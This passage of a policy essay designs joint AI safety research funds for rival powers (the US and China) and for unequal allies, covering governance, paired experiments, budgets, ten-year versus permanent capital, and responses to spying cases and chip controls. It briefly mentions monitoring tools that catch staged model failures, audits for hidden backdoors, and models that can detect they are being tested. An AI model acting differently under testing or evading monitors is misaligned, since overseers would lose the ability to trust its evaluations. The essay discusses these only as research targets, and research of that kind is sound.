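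The main objection is that secrecy would again be a problem. A hidden national laboratory could hire people from the joint one and start with everything they knew, so it would need only a small improvement to pull ahead. Each government would have to trust that the other had no such laboratory. Equal computing capacity would also be very hard for Washington to accept. If Colossus 2 and Horinger were the only data centers in the world, the United States would have to give up 46% of its capacity. The proposal might become more realistic if inspectors could reliably find secret training runs. A much smaller fund could support research on how to do that.

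### A design for rivals

Suppose the United States and China wanted a joint fund of about $20 million a year. The design here and the later one for unequal partners are illustrations built from parts of the older programs. No government has proposed either.

The fund's legal basis could be a short memorandum that a neutral host signs with one lead institution in each country. The American institution could be the US National Science Foundation, since it already runs a parallel program with Israel. A possible Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but says the association faces substantial challenges at home. Because neither institution has authority over national security, an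 official from each government would have to approve the list of permitted topics once a year.

Singapore would be a sensible host, since Bengio and colleagues have already worked there with scientists from both countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* argues more generally that medium-sized countries could act as neutral parties when governments verify agreements. It also calls for democratic countries to have more influence over AI, so Beijing might not regard every host chosen on the paper's advice as neutral.

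Each government would fund only its own scientists, at $9.4 million a year, and the host would also pay $1.2 million for a small secretariat. When a project started, both governments would set aside enough money for its full two years. A joint panel with five scientists from each country would award grants every four months, and a project would need at least three votes from each side. Governments could remove a topic from the list but could not choose or reject individual projects.

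Each American team would be paired with a Chinese team. The two would agree on a written plan, download the same public model and run the same experiment in their own laboratories. The experiment would be small enough for the team with less computing power to run. Each team would send its results to the host in a sealed file, and the host would publish both on the same day. If both teams found that a monitoring tool caught 80% of staged failures, people in either country could believe the figure without trusting the other government. If one team got 80% and the other 50%, they would know that something was wrong with the method or with one team's work.

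The fund would start with verification tools and rules for reporting safety tests, which are among the least risky things for rivals to share. Chinese institutions seem interested in both. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese report with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence and for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their commitments. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, but the report does not represent their employers' positions. The report leaves out military AI, as a joint fund would have to.

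To protect knowledge, the fund would share no model weights and would accept only projects whose results both sides were willing to publish. Either half of the panel could pause a project for 60 days if it began producing something that made models much more capable. Scientists would declare their foreign jobs and funding at the start and get written approval. Companies could run the published software on their own closed models without showing anyone the results.

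This would protect secrets well, but researchers could miss failures that appear only in the newest closed models. The British hacking tests suggest that public models trail closed ones closely enough for much of the work to remain useful. That may not hold for other problems, such as a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

### If a spying case broke out

Suppose American prosecutors charged a Chinese member of one of the paired teams with stealing chip designs from a former employer. That pair would stop work immediately. The annual meeting would probably move online because visas would become difficult to get. Members of Congress would demand an end to the whole fund, and the American government might well suspend new grants while it reviewed the program.

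The other pairs could continue, because they would not need visas, equipment or money from the other country. Under the memorandum, either government could stop new projects with 90 days' notice but would let existing ones finish. If one team dropped out, the other could publish alone, and the host could find a replacement team in a third country. The host would keep copies of every plan, dataset and program. Investigators would find that the fund had never given the accused scientist anything secret.

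The effect of political strain on scientists would be harder to limit. American scientists of Chinese descent might leave the fund for fear of becoming suspects, as many feared during the China Initiative. A determined president could also cancel the American grants despite the memorandum. Even if existing grants continued, a suspension of new ones would leave the fund with no research after two years. The fund could therefore survive a short crisis but not a lasting decision to end cooperation.

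### A design for unequal partners

A leading AI power and a smaller country could share more, especially if they were allies. They could create a foundation by formal agreement, as the United States and Israel did. The agreement would set standard rules on data, patents and research security, so that scientists would not have to negotiate them for every project. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* proposes this for an institute shared by democracies.

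The leading power might pay 80% of the capital and the smaller partner 20%. As in the Israeli case, the smaller partner would hold the money, because it would lose more if the research stopped. Each would appoint five of the ten board members. The leading power's legislators would ask why 80% of the money bought only half the votes. The best answer is that nothing could pass without their side's support, and that the smaller partner would have little reason to defend a fund it did not help run. If the board could not agree on a budget, the previous year's would continue. Companies could donate computing credits but would get no board seats.

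The foundation would spend part of its money on prepaid credits for running experiments on a company's computers. Existing examples, such as Amazon's contribution to the Alignment Project, are small. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on downloadable models. Credits would give the smaller country's scientists access to hardware their government could not afford. Legislators in the leading country would probably like them, since the money would go to its companies. Bucknall and colleagues add that shared computers make it easier to notice when a partner is building something it shouldn't.

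But buying ten years of credits at once would be a mistake, because computing usually gets cheaper and the company selling the credits might not last that long. It would be better to buy about two years' worth at a time from at least two companies. Stanford HAI recommends credits for the short term and a shared computing center later, partly for security. A center makes sense for a large institute, but a fund of this size could afford so few chips that it should probably keep renting.

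Each country would choose a third of the topics, and a joint panel would choose the rest. The smaller country might want to know whether a model's safeguards work in its own languages, which developers may have tested much less than English. Its scientists could write realistic tests that foreigners would struggle to produce. The leading power would benefit too, because anyone with translation software can switch to a language in which the safeguards fail. Scientists would get supervised access to closed models but not to their weights, and sensitive local data would stay in the smaller country. If the agreement ended, existing grants would run to completion, and the partners would divide the remaining capital 80 to 20.

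### A sample budget

These figures are assumptions to show the scale of the two programs. As a rough guide, the Alignment Project's first grants averaged about £450,000, or $600,000.

| Yearly spending | Rival pair | Unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams | $11.2 million, for 16 teams in 8 pairs | $9.0 million, for teams in both countries |
| Computing | $4.8 million, bought separately | $7.0 million, mostly in prepaid credits |
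| Outside experts who look for flaws and backdoors | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Training and visits | None | $1.0 million |
| Administration and meetings | $1.2 million, paid by the host | $1.3 million |
| Reserve for finishing projects | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | **$20.0 million** | **$20.0 million** |

The rival pair spends more on teams because it runs every experiment twice. It also spends more on finding flaws because each side has to consider that the other might have hidden something in the software.

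### Ten years or forever

The unequal partners could put in enough money to pay for research indefinitely, or they could plan to spend all of it in ten years. The second option is much cheaper. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation and *n* the number of years, the fund needs

*capital = yearly spending × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r*

A fund that spends $20 million a year on research for ten years, in constant prices, would need about $166 million at the start, assuming a 3.5% return and payments at the end of each year. It would still have $90 million after five years and would run out with the tenth payment. A permanent endowment would need $571 million for the same yearly spending. The leading power's 80% share would be $133 million for the ten-year fund and $457 million for the endowment.

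| Return after inflation | Ten-year fund | Permanent endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $180 million | $1 billion |
| 3.5% | $166 million | $571 million |
| 5% | $154 million | $400 million |

The ten-year fund also depends much less on investment returns. If the return were 2% instead of 3.5%, the ten-year fund would need 8% more capital and the endowment would need 75% more.

The strongest reason for a short horizon is that the most important years for AI safety may come soon. Resolution expects superintelligence could arrive within the next few years and argues for spending quickly to keep up with the companies building it. Its own grant is worth $160 million, nearly as much as the two governments would need for their ten-year fund. Other researchers expect slower progress, but even a moderate chance that Resolution is right would make a permanent endowment a poor choice. The endowment would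 keep $571 million invested while spending $20 million a year. Spending the same capital over ten years would provide almost $69 million a year.

A permanent fund also has advantages. People will probably need safety research for as long as they build new AI systems, and experienced teams are hard to reassemble once they break up. A fixed end date also creates the risk that no one will renew the program. The clean energy center ended when its plans ran out and no leader arranged another phase, while the US-Israel foundation kept going for four decades without new capital.

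On balance, ten years suits AI better, provided the governments decide on new money well before the end. They could decide after the seventh year, when the fund would still have $56 million, enough for three more years of grants. If the talks failed, teams would have time to finish their work. The partners could also spend more at the beginning. Paying out $30 million a year for five years and then $10 million a year for the next five would require about $173 million, slightly more than even payments would.

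Rivals can't easily make this choice, because neither would trust the other with the capital. Each could promise ten years of funding for its own scientists, but its legislature would usually have to approve the money every year.

### If new chip controls arrived

The unequal design is more vulnerable to changes in export rules than to a spying case. If the leading power restricted both the sale and the remote use of its best chips without exempting the smaller partner, the companies would have to obey. The smaller country's scientists could then immediately lose access to their prepaid credits, putting up to $7 million a year in planned computing in doubt.

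Salaries and grants would continue, since the smaller partner would hold the capital and the board would not need a new vote from either legislature. Teams in the leading country could still run experiments that both sides had designed. Their partners could analyze the results and test smaller models on machines they already owned. But if this arrangement lasted a year or more, the smaller country's scientists would become assistants in someone else's program, and their government might reasonably ask why it was still paying.

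The founding agreement could exempt the fund from later controls, but a new law could override that exemption. Requiring companies to refund unused credits in cash would be safer, because the fund could then spend the money elsewhere. The partners could also agree from the start that staff in the leading country would run the most demanding experiments and send back only the results. Later controls might then block little of the joint work.

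The same controls would do less immediate damage to the design for rivals, because no chips or credits would cross the border. But Chinese teams would have more trouble replacing old hardware, so the matched experiments would gradually have to shrink.
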